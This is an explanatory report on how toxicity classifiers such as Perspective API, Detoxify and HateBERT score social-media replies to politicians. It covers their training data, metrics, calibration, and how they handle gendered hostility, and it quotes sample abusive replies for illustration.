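# Reliability of Toxicity and Threat Classifiers on Social-Media Replies, and Their Treatment of Gendered Hostility

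## What do toxicity and threat classifiers measure?

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely a reader is to find it toxic. Many classifiers also give scores for insults, threats or sexual content. Newspapers adopted them to help moderators sort reader comments. Researchers, campaign groups and public bodies now also use them to count abuse in replies to politicians, journalists and other public figures, and often to compare the abuse women and men receive. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google.

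A team at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, made such a count for the 2024 European Parliament elections. It collected over 3.2 million responses on X to 88 candidates from France, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, scored them with Perspective, and counted as toxic the replies that scored above a set threshold. Sala reports the results in *Women in politics targeted with more personal, sexualised attacks*. Women received more toxic replies than men, but they also received more replies overall, and the share of toxic replies did not differ significantly between women and men. The team then read nearly 2,700 of the highest-scoring replies. Of these, 71% went to women, no doubt partly because women received more replies overall. Men mostly faced accusations of corruption, dishonesty or incompetence, while women faced sexist slurs, sexual remarks and demands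 that they leave politics.

The share of toxic replies showed no clear gap, but human review for sexism showed a wide one. Both results can be right, because the two methods measure different things.

### What Perspective scores

Perspective scores each text on six main qualities, which it calls attributes. Jigsaw defines each in a sentence or two, and the documentation for garak, an open-source tool for testing language models, reproduces these definitions. The replies in the right-hand column are invented.

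| Attribute | Jigsaw's definition | A reply that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment, "likely to make people leave a discussion" | "What drivel. Do us all a favour and stop talking." |
| Severe toxicity | a "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful comment", or one otherwise "very likely to make a user leave a discussion" | "You are vermin, and so is everyone who voted for you." |
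| Identity attack | "negative or hateful comments targeting someone because of their identity" | "Immigrants like you should never sit in our parliament." |
| Insult | "insulting, inflammatory, or negative comment towards a person or a group of people" | "You are a liar and an idiot." |
| Threat | "an intention to inflict pain, injury, or violence against an individual or group" | "I'll be outside your office tonight with a bat." |
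| Profanity | "swear words, curse words, or other obscene or profane language" | "Bloody hell, what a result, well done!" |

Real replies usually fit more than one attribute. "Shut your mouth, you stupid bitch, or I'll come and shut it for you" is rude, insulting, profane and threatening, and many readers would call it an attack on the target as a woman. Adding up the counts for each attribute therefore overstates the number of toxic replies. The Samara Centre for Democracy, a Canadian non-profit, ran a bot over 2,550,098 tweets to 298 candidates and party leaders in Canada's 2021 federal election. Its *SAMbot 2021 Federal Election Report* (2022) lists 421,141 insults, 291,393 threats, 212,059 identity attacks, 200,785 cases of profanity and 144,177 of sexually explicit content, almost 1.27 million labels in all. Justin Trudeau received about 200,000 likely toxic tweets, 42% of all such tweets,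 so the total was near half a million and each carried more than two labels on average. The bot labelled 11% of all tweets as threats, more than it labelled as profanity, which is hard to reconcile with the everyday meaning of a threat.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw never explains how Perspective's attributes relate to one another or to toxicity as a whole, or whether the list is complete. They also question the idea that toxicity drives people away. In an experiment they cite, removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time those people spent there, and on Twitter toxic conversations tended to grow larger than civil ones. Some readers leave and others join in, so a definition that depends on people leaving treats readers' differing reactions as a property of the text.

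Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, stress that a score expresses how likely a reader is to see the attribute in the text. It is easy to misread as a measure of how bad a reply is, but a mildly rude reply that is unmistakably rude can score higher than a menacing one that half the readers would take as a joke.

None of Perspective's attributes is specific to sexism. The closest is identity attack, which groups gender with race, religion and other identities. Perspective also has an experimental attribute for sexually explicit text, defined as "references to sexual acts, body parts, or other lewd content", but garak's documentation lists it for English only and the six main attributes for 18 languages.

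### Toxicity, hate speech and gendered hostility

*Evaluation in Online Safety* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, quotes a definition of hate speech that covers dehumanisation, expressions of contempt, threats and incitement against a person or community because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, disability, sex or gender identity. Toxicity also includes rudeness unrelated to any such characteristic, but it can exclude a courteous sentence that expresses contempt for a whole group.

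*Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) compares Perspective's toxicity and identity attack scores on GPT-HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. The scores differed most on swearing without hate, abuse of individuals, and slurs reclaimed by members of the targeted group, all of which got high toxicity scores and low identity attack scores. The identity attack score matched the hate speech labels better for every target group, as expected from its definition.

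Comparisons of women and men need to separate hostility towards women from gendered hostility, which studies often conflate. Hostility towards women is any hostile reply that targets a woman, whatever its content. Gendered hostility is hostility whose content concerns the target's gender, such as sexist slurs, sexual remarks, or telling a woman she does not belong in politics. Replying "You are a liar and an idiot" to a woman minister is hostility towards women but not gendered hostility. The coding rules in *Online Misogyny Against Female Candidates in the 2022 Brazilian Elections* (2024) make the same distinction. Under these rules, a message that attacks a candidate's plan for free kindergartens and calls her stupid is toxic but not misogynistic, because it attacks neither women nor traits associated with them.

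Gendered hostility does not always contain rude words. Matlach, Castillo Small and colleagues studied TikTok comments to French, German and Hungarian candidates in 2024 and found some that demeaned women for their ability, age and appearance, and others that repeatedly and deliberately misgendered them. A post on OxPol, the University of Oxford's politics blog, gives the example of asking a woman MP "did you run this by your husband?" The post discusses a toxicity tool that the BBC built to study abuse of MPs. The tool rated "you are a poo poo head" 77% likely to be toxic and returned an inconclusive result for "your kind don't belong in politics". This is unsurprising for a tool meant to find rudeness, but it is a serious problem when a study presents the output as a measure of who is being pushed out of public life.

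Measuring hostility towards women raises a separate difficulty, because Perspective receives a comment's text but not its target. Researchers have to identify the target themselves, and they normally assume that a reply attacks the person it answers. This is often wrong, because commenters quarrel with one another and supporters of a politician swear about her opponents. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected 560,412 Instagram comments on posts by ten women politicians in the United States and removed 139,051 that appeared to answer other users. Studies of mentions, which collect every post that names an account, have the same problem on a larger scale.

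People also judge identical words differently depending on who is targeted. King's College London's *Women politicians face 'double burden' of online toxicity* (2025) describes experiments in which Anne Rasmussen and Gregory Eady showed politicians and citizens in four countries pairs of invented Twitter exchanges and asked which was more toxic. Respondents were 6% more likely to pick an exchange if the politician under attack was a woman. In a follow-up, they more often attributed attacks on women to misogyny and a wish to drive the politician from office. Perspective gives the same words the same score whoever receives them. That suits a study of language, but it would leave a study of harm incomplete.

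*Abusing Women in Politics* (2024), a study by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, separates toxicity from abuse more clearly than most. It reports that 17,384 of the remaining 421,361 comments, about 4%, scored 0.7 or more for toxicity, but warns that "toxicity is not the same as abuse". The study excluded high-scoring comments such as "You're fucked in the head" because they did not clearly break Instagram's rules. To identify abuse, staff used the scores and a keyword search to find candidates, then read them and settled on 1,000 comments. At least two researchers agreed that 77% of these contained gendered terms. Because the comments were chosen for being abusive, and the keyword search may have favoured gendered slurs, the 77% is not an estimate for comments to women politicians in general. The study also had no comparison group of men.

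The measured rate of hostility depends heavily on the concept chosen. Tenove and Tworek analysed over a million tweets to candidates in Canada's 2019 federal election and classed about 40% of them as uncivil and 16% as abusive.

Many researchers overlook the difference between what a classifier scores and what they are studying. Hartmann and colleagues found three practices in the literature. Some researchers use the toxicity score to measure toxicity. Others use the identity attack score as a proxy for hate speech and usually acknowledge that the two differ. A third group studies hate speech or political incivility using the toxicity score, without mentioning the difference.

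### Counting errors

A classifier can also be wrong about what it is meant to measure. Checking this requires reference labels, which are human judgements of the same replies. Suppose people judge 10 of 100 replies to be toxic, while a study flags every reply that the classifier scores at 0.7 or higher.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans judge toxic | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Humans judge harmless | 8 | 82 | 90 |
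| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Suppose humans judge 10 of 100 replies toxic, and a classifier flags 16 replies, including 8 of those 10. Precision is the share of flagged replies that humans judge toxic (8 of 16, or 0.50). Recall is the share of toxic replies that the classifier flags (8 of 10, or 0.80). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags (8 of 90, or about 0.09). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.50 × 0.80 ÷ (0.50 + 0.80), or about 0.62. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, so flagging every reply would give a low F1 here despite perfect recall.

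Half the flags here are wrong, although the classifier misjudges only one harmless reply in eleven. This happens because prevalence, the true share of toxic replies, is low. Harmless replies outnumber toxic ones nine to one, so even a small error rate on them produces as many wrong flags as correct ones.

If the threshold is raised to 0.9 and 5 toxic replies and 1 harmless one still clear it, precision rises to 0.83 and recall drops to 0.50. A study using 0.7 would report that 16% of replies are toxic, and a study using 0.9 would report 6%, when the true share is 10%. Thresholds also vary widely in practice. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* uses 0.5, the Center for Countering Digital Hate used 0.7, and Coral, a comment system for news sites, uses 0.8 by default.

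AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) cites Jigsaw's documentation for an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99 on test sets. The 100 replies above contain 900 pairs of one toxic and one harmless reply, and the figures at both thresholds are consistent with the toxic reply scoring higher in as many as 881 of them, an AUC of 0.98. Even then, half the flags at the 0.7 threshold would be wrong. A high AUC is therefore good evidence that a classifier can sort comments for a moderator, but weak evidence that its count of toxic replies is right.

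### The tools and their users

Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. The women's accounts convinced the staff that abuse drives people out of conversations. The service went public in February 2017 and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day. The New York Times was among the publishers that built it into their comment systems, and the Spanish newspaper El País used it to warn commenters before they posted. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation, because models always make some mistakes, and against using scores to judge a person's character.

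Other tools work on different terms, and the way each computes its scores differs as well:

- Detoxify, from the company Unitary, is the most used open alternative. Its makers trained it on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.
- Fine-tuned models start from a general language model such as Google's BERT, which researchers train further on examples labelled for the concept they care about. Ofcom set Perspective against HateXplain, a model trained on data much like the test set. HateXplain found most of the hate speech and Perspective missed most of it. HateXplain had home advantage, but then that is the argument for fine-tuning.
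- Commercial moderation services include OpenAI's free endpoint, which returns scores under thirteen fixed categories. Its "hate" category names gender among the grounds, according to *HateBench* (2025), a comparison of hate speech detectors.
- Prompted large language models take the definition from the user, who writes out what counts as gendered hostility and asks for a verdict. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models for screening text, accept a written policy in the same way. The choice of concept then rests with whoever writes the prompt.

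Perspective has been the standard tool in research. Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for testing other detectors, 61 to evaluate text written by language models, and 29 to filter the models' training data. Another 18 criticised the tool. The remaining 50 used it to measure online discourse, the category that covers studies of replies to politicians. Campaigners and public bodies have also used it in reports not counted among the 241 papers.

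Jigsaw is closing Perspective, which will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved, that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and that it is turning to new challenges. It offers users no direct help in moving to another service, and there is no settled replacement. After the closure, nobody will be able to check published results by running the same replies through Perspective again. Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 public datasets and published the scores, so at least those can still be checked.

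## How does a classifier turn a reply into a score?

Suppose a woman MP posts about a vote on pensions and someone replies, "You clown, get back in the kitchen." Jigsaw and Unitary fitted their classifiers, which are statistical models, to large collections of comments that people had already judged, and did not write rules for words like "clown" or "kitchen." The reply's score therefore depends on which comments were in the collection, what question the raters answered, and how the model generalizes from their answers to a new reply.

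### From raters' answers to a label

The method behind Perspective began with comments from Wikipedia's public talk pages, where editors discuss articles. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes how staff of the Wikimedia Foundation and Jigsaw drew comments from an archive of 63 million and paid crowd workers to judge whether each one contained a personal attack. The workers first had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten workers judged each comment.

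A random sample contained too few attacks for training. Most raters saw an attack in only 0.9% of its 37,611 comments. The team therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, written around the time of the block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. The combined set had 11.7% attacks, thirteen times the rate in the random sample. Developers usually enrich their data in a similar way to give the model enough examples of what it should detect. But a model fitted to enriched data will give probabilities that are too high for ordinary comments unless developers correct them.

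The ten answers must then be combined into one label, usually the majority verdict that a comment is an attack (1) or not (0). Wulczyn and colleagues also tried using the share of raters who called it an attack. If 7 of 10 raters call "You clown, get back in the kitchen" an attack, its label is 0.7. Models fitted to shares did better than otherwise similar models fitted to majority verdicts, even at predicting the majority verdict. For the best design, a small neural network working on sequences of characters, AUC rose from 0.959 to 0.966. The choice of label also changes what the score means. A model fitted to shares predicts what fraction of raters would call the comment an attack, while a model fitted to majority verdicts predicts how likely it is that most of them would.

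Raters often disagreed. The Wikipedia data had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Wulczyn and colleagues found this to be in line with other crowdsourced work on abuse. A label of 0.7 is therefore better understood as a record of split opinion than as an imprecise measurement of some fact about the comment.

Jigsaw asked crowd workers to rate each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say, or not toxic. Rieder and Skop report that the instructions contained eight examples. Workers also answered yes-or-no questions about whether the comment was obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening, or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw fitted a separate attribute to each question. Jigsaw derived severe toxicity from the "very toxic" answers.

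A second large source is Civil Comments, a commenting platform for news sites that closed at the end of 2017 and released about 2 million public comments. Jigsaw paid for the ratings, and each label is the share of raters who chose it, according to the dataset description in *Civil Comments*. Hugging Face's copy of *Civil Comments* includes this comment: "This bitch is nuts. Who would read a book by a woman." Its labels are 0.83 for toxicity, 0.83 for insult, 0.66 for obscenity, 0.06 for sexually explicit content, 0 for threat and only 0.34 for identity attack. (The decimals fit a panel of 65 raters.) About two thirds of the raters did not count a comment that dismisses all women writers as an attack on identity, and a model that reproduced their answers perfectly would give it an identity attack score of 0.34, well below any threshold in common use. This is one comment out of 2 million,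 but it illustrates that a low identity attack score for a sexist reply can come from the raters rather than from a fault in the model.

Other labels came from The New York Times, which gave Jigsaw 16 million comments dating back to 2007, with the tags its moderators had added to the ones they rejected. Jigsaw built eight experimental attributes from these, including "inflammatory", "unsubstantial" and "attack on author". Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that the moderators had tagged most rejected comments "inflammatory", and would probably have used more specific tags if they had known a model would depend on them. These attributes reflect what one newspaper wanted in its comment section, which may have little to do with abuse.

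### From words to a number

Many classifiers, including Detoxify, build on Google's BERT. BERT first splits a reply into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at the start. "You clown, get back in the kitchen" becomes the marker, seven words and a comma. BERT then replaces each token with a list of 768 numbers, called a vector, that depends on the token and its position.

Twelve layers of processing follow, and the central operation in each is attention. Attention updates each token's vector by mixing in the vectors of the other tokens, in proportions that depend on the text. For token i, the weight on token j is

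a_ij = softmax_j (q_i · k_j / √d)

where q_i and k_j are vectors that the model computes from the two tokens, d is their length, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The updated vector for token i is the sum of a_ij · v_j over all tokens j, where v_j is a third vector that the model computes from token j. Each BERT layer does this twelve times in parallel, with different numbers, and then passes every vector through a small neural network. The result is that "clown" next to "you" ends up with a different vector from "clown" in "the clown made the children laugh". "Kitchen" after "get back in the" can likewise differ from "kitchen" in an estate agent's listing.

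The numbers that govern attention come from pretraining, which needs no human labels. BERT's developers trained it to fill in hidden words and to predict whether one sentence follows another, according to *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022). The text came from English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, according to *A BERT-Based Transfer Learning Approach for Hate Speech Detection in Online* (2019).

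After the last layer, the vector for the marker at the start serves as a summary of the whole reply. Call it h. The classifier has a list of weights w and a constant b for each attribute, and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function converts w·h + b, which can be any number, to a score between 0 and 1. A value of 0 gives a score of 0.5, 0.85 gives 0.70, and −0.41 gives 0.40. All the attributes use the same h, but each has its own w and b, and the scores don't have to add up to 1. For example, the kitchen reply could get 0.9 for insult and 0.8 for toxicity.

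At first w and b are arbitrary, and the developers set them by fine-tuning the model on labelled comments. They measure each mistake with binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is the label and p the score. Suppose the kitchen reply is in the training data with a label of 0.7 and the model scores it 0.4. The loss is −[0.7 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6], or about 0.79. At a score of 0.7 it would be about 0.61, the lowest value possible for this label, and at 0.95 it would be back up to about 0.93. The slope of the loss with respect to w·h + b is simply p − y. Here it is −0.3, so the training software raises the score a little. It changes w and b and usually the numbers inside BERT too, and then goes on to the next batch of comments. Once the score reaches 0.7 the slope is zero and the reply exerts no further pull. With a majority label of 1, the pull would continue all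 the way towards a score of 1, and the three raters who disagreed would leave no trace.

Fine-tuning reinforces any pattern in the text that goes with the label, even one unrelated to abuse. Unitary, which released the Detoxify classifier in 2020, gives an example in *How well can we detoxify comments online?* Detoxify gave "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.70%, but only 0.05% without the word "stupid". Attention would allow a model to distinguish a stupid essay from a stupid person, but commenters presumably use the word mostly about each other, so the training data did little to teach the distinction. Detoxify also responds to more than rude words, since it scored "Women are not as smart as men" at 91.41%.

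### How Perspective, Detoxify and HateBERT differ in training

Perspective's model has changed several times. The early work with Wikipedia used counts of short sequences of words or characters. By 2021, when Rieder and Skop examined it, the service represented each word by a vector from GloVe, an open-source algorithm, and fed the sequence of vectors to a neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement that works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, and forms its own groups of one to four bytes instead of using a fixed list of tokens. A fixed list can break "cl0wn" into unhelpful pieces, and working on bytes makes a model less sensitive to such spellings.

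Jigsaw pretrained this model on about 4.6 billion messages and comments, many of them sent in by Perspective's clients for scoring, and an equal amount of general web text in many languages. The model was again trained to restore hidden text, in stretches averaging 20 bytes. Jigsaw then fine-tuned it on 38 million records, mainly from live traffic, which Jigsaw had translated into several languages and human annotators had rated. Most of the records were in English. As described above, the last step uses a pooled vector, one output per attribute and a sigmoid cross-entropy loss.

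In December 2021 Jigsaw began using the new model for ten additional languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Dutch and Czech, and kept the existing models for the languages it already supported. In English, a BERT model that Jigsaw had pretrained on comments still ranked test comments slightly better than the new model (AUC 0.982 against 0.977). Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to the new model later. A study that compared English and Dutch replies in 2022 may therefore have compared scores from two different models.

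Later changes are hard to trace, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of changes or letting users choose a version. Hartmann and colleagues report that researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, with a later version. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number rated toxic fell by 49%. If researchers scored each set of replies as it came in, a rise or fall in toxic replies between two elections could be due to a change in Perspective.

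Detoxify is easier to specify exactly, because anyone can download it and keep a copy. It consists of three models, each fine-tuned on data from one of Jigsaw's public competitions. The "original" model is BERT fine-tuned on Wikipedia comments. The "unbiased" model starts from RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, and uses Civil Comments. Its loss gives extra weight to comments whose raters noted a mention of an identity, such as woman, Muslim or gay, so that the model is less likely to treat the mention itself as toxic. The "multilingual" model starts from XLM-RoBERTa, which was pretrained on 100 languages, and combines both sets of comments. Detoxify covers seven languages. A researcher still has to record which copy was used, because the versions on the Hugging Face website give different results from Unitary's own software library, according to the model card for Unitary's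 *unbiased-toxic-roberta*.

HateBERT differs from both in that its developers added a training stage before fine-tuning. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021), in *HateBERT*, took a standard BERT and continued the hidden-word task on 1,478,348 unlabelled comments from Reddit communities that the site had banned for hosting abusive or hateful content. After this training, HateBERT's most likely words to complete "Women are ..." were "stupid", "dumb" and "idiots", while BERT's were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included".

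HateBERT has to be fine-tuned before it can score toxicity, and its scores then reflect the definition used to label the training data. Caselli and colleagues fine-tuned it on tweets labelled only for hatred of women and migrants, then tested it on tweets labelled for any offensive language. It found 18% of the offensive tweets, and BERT found 22% under the same conditions. These low figures don't make the models useless, since most offensive language is not hatred of women or migrants and the models had been trained to ignore it. But a researcher who downloads a fine-tuned model has to find out what its raters were labelling, because the model's name doesn't show this.

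| Tool | Text for pretraining | Labelled comments | What a rater judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective (model of 2021) | Online comments and web text in many languages | 38 million, mainly from live traffic | Toxicity and its subtypes |
| Detoxify | General text, in up to 100 languages | Wikipedia comments, Civil Comments | Toxicity and its subtypes |
| HateBERT | Books, Wikipedia, then banned Reddit communities | Chosen by the user | Depends on the user's data |

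### Classifying with a prompt

A large language model can do this task without fine-tuning. The researcher writes a prompt that contains the definition and the reply and asks for a 1 or a 0. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including "1" and "0", and with the randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero, the software returns the more likely of the two. Some services also report the probabilities, in which case P(1) / (P(1) + P(0)) can serve as a score. The model learned the link between kitchens and sexism during general pretraining, from text in which people use the stereotype or complain about it.

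Jarman, in *Toll of Trolls*, used this method with GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, in August 2023 on mentions of 3,399 members of the lower houses of US state legislatures, from a collection of over 3 million. Jarman asked separately whether a mention was hostile and whether it was gendered. A mention was hostile if it contained, among other things, rudeness, vulgarity, threats, a dismissive tone or a call for the legislator to resign. It was gendered if it referred to the legislator's gender, appearance, relationships or role as a parent, or used a gendered slur. Combining the two answers separates gendered hostility from general hostility. For example, "You clown, get back in the kitchen" would count as both hostile and gendered.

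Expert coders given the same instructions checked GPT-4's results, which reached an F1 of 0.75 for hostility and 0.74 for gendered content. Jarman then used GPT-4's answers as training labels for two smaller models, HateBERT for hostility and BERTweet, a BERT model pretrained on tweets, for gendered content. These scored 0.77 and 0.81 on the experts' check. In this process, GPT-4 replaces the crowd raters, working from a paragraph of instructions.

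Jarman's definition is open to dispute because it counts a polite request to resign as hostile, though many people would consider such a request ordinary politics. Readers can at least see the definition and disagree with it, unlike the choices of Perspective's raters, which are hidden. But a small change in a prompt's wording can change the labels, and Hartmann and colleagues remark that researchers track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked models. They also point out that OpenAI's moderation service offers its classifier under a name that always refers to the latest version, so the model may change without notice.

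### What a score of 0.7 means

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 70% of replies scoring 0.7 are toxic. According to Jigsaw's documentation, which a user quotes on GitHub, a score of 0.8 indicates that "8 out of 10 people would perceive that comment as toxic". This reading would suit a model trained to predict the share of raters who find a comment toxic. But Jigsaw also rescaled the scores after training. According to 2017 technical documentation cited by Hartmann and colleagues, it normalised them against a set of comments that was half toxic. After that step, a score of 0.7 can mean at best that 70% of comments with this score are toxic when half of all comments are. In most studies, far fewer than half of replies to politicians are toxic.

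A score calibrated on a balanced set of comments overstates the probability of toxicity when toxic replies are rare. Suppose a balanced set has 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless comments, and 1,000 of them score 0.7. If the score is calibrated, 700 of these are toxic and 300 are harmless, so 7% of all the toxic comments and 3% of all the harmless ones get this score. If the same percentages hold for 10,000 replies of which only 2% are toxic, 14 of the 200 toxic replies and 294 of the 9,800 harmless ones score 0.7. Of these 308 replies, about 4.5% are toxic.

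In general, the odds of toxicity at a given score are the odds in the balanced set multiplied by the odds of toxicity among all replies: (0.7/0.3) × (0.02/0.98) is about 0.048, which is a probability of 4.5%. The same sum for other values gives:

| Score | Probability of toxicity if half of all replies are toxic | If 10% are toxic | If 2% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 4.5% |
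| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.98 | 98% | 84% | 50% |

Each probability applies only to replies with exactly that score. A study that counts everything above 0.7 also includes replies at 0.9 and 0.98, so the share of its flags that are right will be higher than the probability in the 0.7 row. The calculation also assumes that the study's toxic replies resemble the toxic comments in Jigsaw's set and that its harmless replies resemble the harmless ones, which is doubtful for political arguments on X.

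Researchers can avoid the assumption by checking scores against fresh human judgements. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, did so with 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. They picked 1,000 tweets, 50 from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective scores, and five annotators judged them by Perspective's published definition of toxicity. Tweets that scored about 0.7 had a probability of about 0.2 of being toxic. Low prevalence probably explains part of the gap. The annotators, who had weeks of training and no access to Jigsaw's rating instructions, may also have been stricter than crowd workers about what counts as toxic. They also differed widely from one another, with one finding 12 toxic tweets in the sample and another finding 103.

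Vidgen and colleagues then fitted a curve that converts each raw score into the probability that most annotators would label the tweet toxic. On held-out tweets, the conversion reduced the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the annotators' verdict (0 or 1), from 0.25 to 0.06. AUC stays the same because the conversion doesn't change the order of the tweets. Researchers can estimate the number of toxic tweets by adding up the calibrated probabilities, without choosing a threshold. For example, fifty tweets with a true probability of 0.2 each should contain about ten toxic ones. Adding up Perspective's raw scores would give far too high a total.

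Jigsaw may not have meant the normalisation for this purpose. Vidgen and colleagues understood it mainly as a way to keep 0.8 a useful cutoff for moderators each time the model changed, which is a sensible aim for a comment section.

### What the raters judged, and what they could not know

Jigsaw's public definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave. But the instructions to raters, as Rieder and Skop quote them, asked for a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Under this wording either part is enough, as Hartmann and colleagues also note. Perspective's models were therefore fitted to a broader definition than the one its users read. The instructions may not have been uniform, since Unitary's account of the competition data has "that is somewhat likely" in place of "or otherwise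 somewhat likely".

The difference matters for hostility that is polite on the surface. If a stranger replies to a woman councillor, "Your daughter's school looks lovely," the reply isn't rude, so it falls outside the public definition. But it could easily drive her off the platform, so it falls inside the raters' version. "What a load of crap" in a lively argument about parking is rude, and would count for the raters even if nobody was going to leave because of it. If a study reports its results as the share of replies likely to silence women, its conclusion depends on the labels identifying replies that drive people away, but many of the labels may rest on rudeness alone.

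The raters could hardly have caught the remark about the school because, like Perspective, they saw only the comment's text. They did not know who wrote it, who it referred to or what came before it. Wulczyn and colleagues chose to use only the text, partly so that journalists and Wikipedia editors could test a model by typing in examples, and partly so that it would work outside Wikipedia. This choice also made the tool simple enough for hundreds of research projects to adopt.

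Hartmann and colleagues cite research that found Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit Jigsaw's published documentation does not mention. Most replies on X are shorter, but Instagram and YouTube allow much longer comments, and an insult in the last line of a long one would not affect its score. The limit may be lower for text in other scripts. Lees and colleagues set their model's maximum input at 512 bytes, and an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. If Perspective kept that maximum, it would have cut off Arabic comments after about 256 letters and Chinese ones after about 170 characters.

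The missing context is the more serious problem for replies. "You clown, get back in the kitchen" is a sexist insult when a stranger sends it to a woman MP, but a joke when a fan sends it to a television chef who has just fallen over in a charity football match. Raters would label replies differently if they knew the context. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that people judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context, and that the raters' own gender, age and politics also affected their judgement.

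## How often are the scores wrong on real replies?

Few researchers have published results from checking a classifier against human judgement on replies to public figures. Vidgen and colleagues' recalibration of Perspective on tweets to British candidates is an exception. Most of the other evidence comes from related text, such as tweets that mention politicians, politicians' own posts, random tweets, Reddit posts and comments under news articles. Human readers rejected about half to three quarters of Perspective's flags in the tests below that report its precision, at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.9.

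### Two early checks

ParityBOT was a Twitter bot that used Perspective to score tweets mentioning women candidates' accounts and posted an encouraging message when a tweet's toxicity score passed a threshold. *#ContextMatters* (Comer, Work and colleagues, 2021) reports that during New Zealand's 2020 election the bot scored 199,578 tweets and flagged the 4,575 that scored above 0.9. Three reviewers sorted a random sample of 355 flagged tweets, confirming 184 as toxic (52%) and rejecting 171.

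The reviewers were told to call a tweet toxic only if they felt quite certain, which probably lowered the share they confirmed. They had almost no other guidance and saw the text without emojis or pictures. Each judged 100 tweets alone, and all three judged another 55. Their agreement on those 55 was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. If each reviewer called about half of them toxic, two reviewers gave the same answer on about 61%, compared with 50% by chance.

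Kappa would have been higher on a sample of all the tweets. This sample included only tweets that scored above 0.9, so it left out thousands of plainly harmless ones that anyone would agree on. It therefore can't be used to estimate recall either, though the team did find insults that the bot had missed, such as "Climate Barbie" for a Canadian minister. ParityBOT's totals also can't be used to compare countries. The team set the threshold at 0.99 in the United States, largely to keep the bot from posting too often, and it flagged 0.1% of tweets there, compared with 2.3% in New Zealand.

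For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Five participants rated each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When Perspective gave a comment a 90% chance of being toxic, only half of the participants agreed, although Jigsaw's interpretation of the score implies that nine in ten should have. Instagram's classifier, which prompts users to reconsider hostile comments, flagged only 27% of the comments that most participants found toxic.

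Participants disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments. Disagreement would be less common on ordinary comments, because the team deliberately collected more from the middle of Perspective's range. It did so after a pilot with 800 comments, in which raters agreed 90% of the time on comments scoring below 0.1 and 80% of the time on those above 0.9, but only about 65% of the time on those between 0.7 and 0.8. Counting replies above 0.7 therefore puts the cut-off among the comments people disagree on most. A small change in the threshold, or in who does the rating, moves many replies from one side to the other.

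Some of the disagreement comes from differences in people's experiences and identities. Participants who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a comment toxic. So were LGBTQ+ participants, whose odds of doing so were 1.64 times those of others, all else equal. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user, which raised accuracy by 86% on average. This suits a filter that hides comments from one person, but a researcher counting the abuse in a politician's replies needs one threshold for all the replies and has to decide whose judgement it should match.

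### What disagreement does to an accuracy figure

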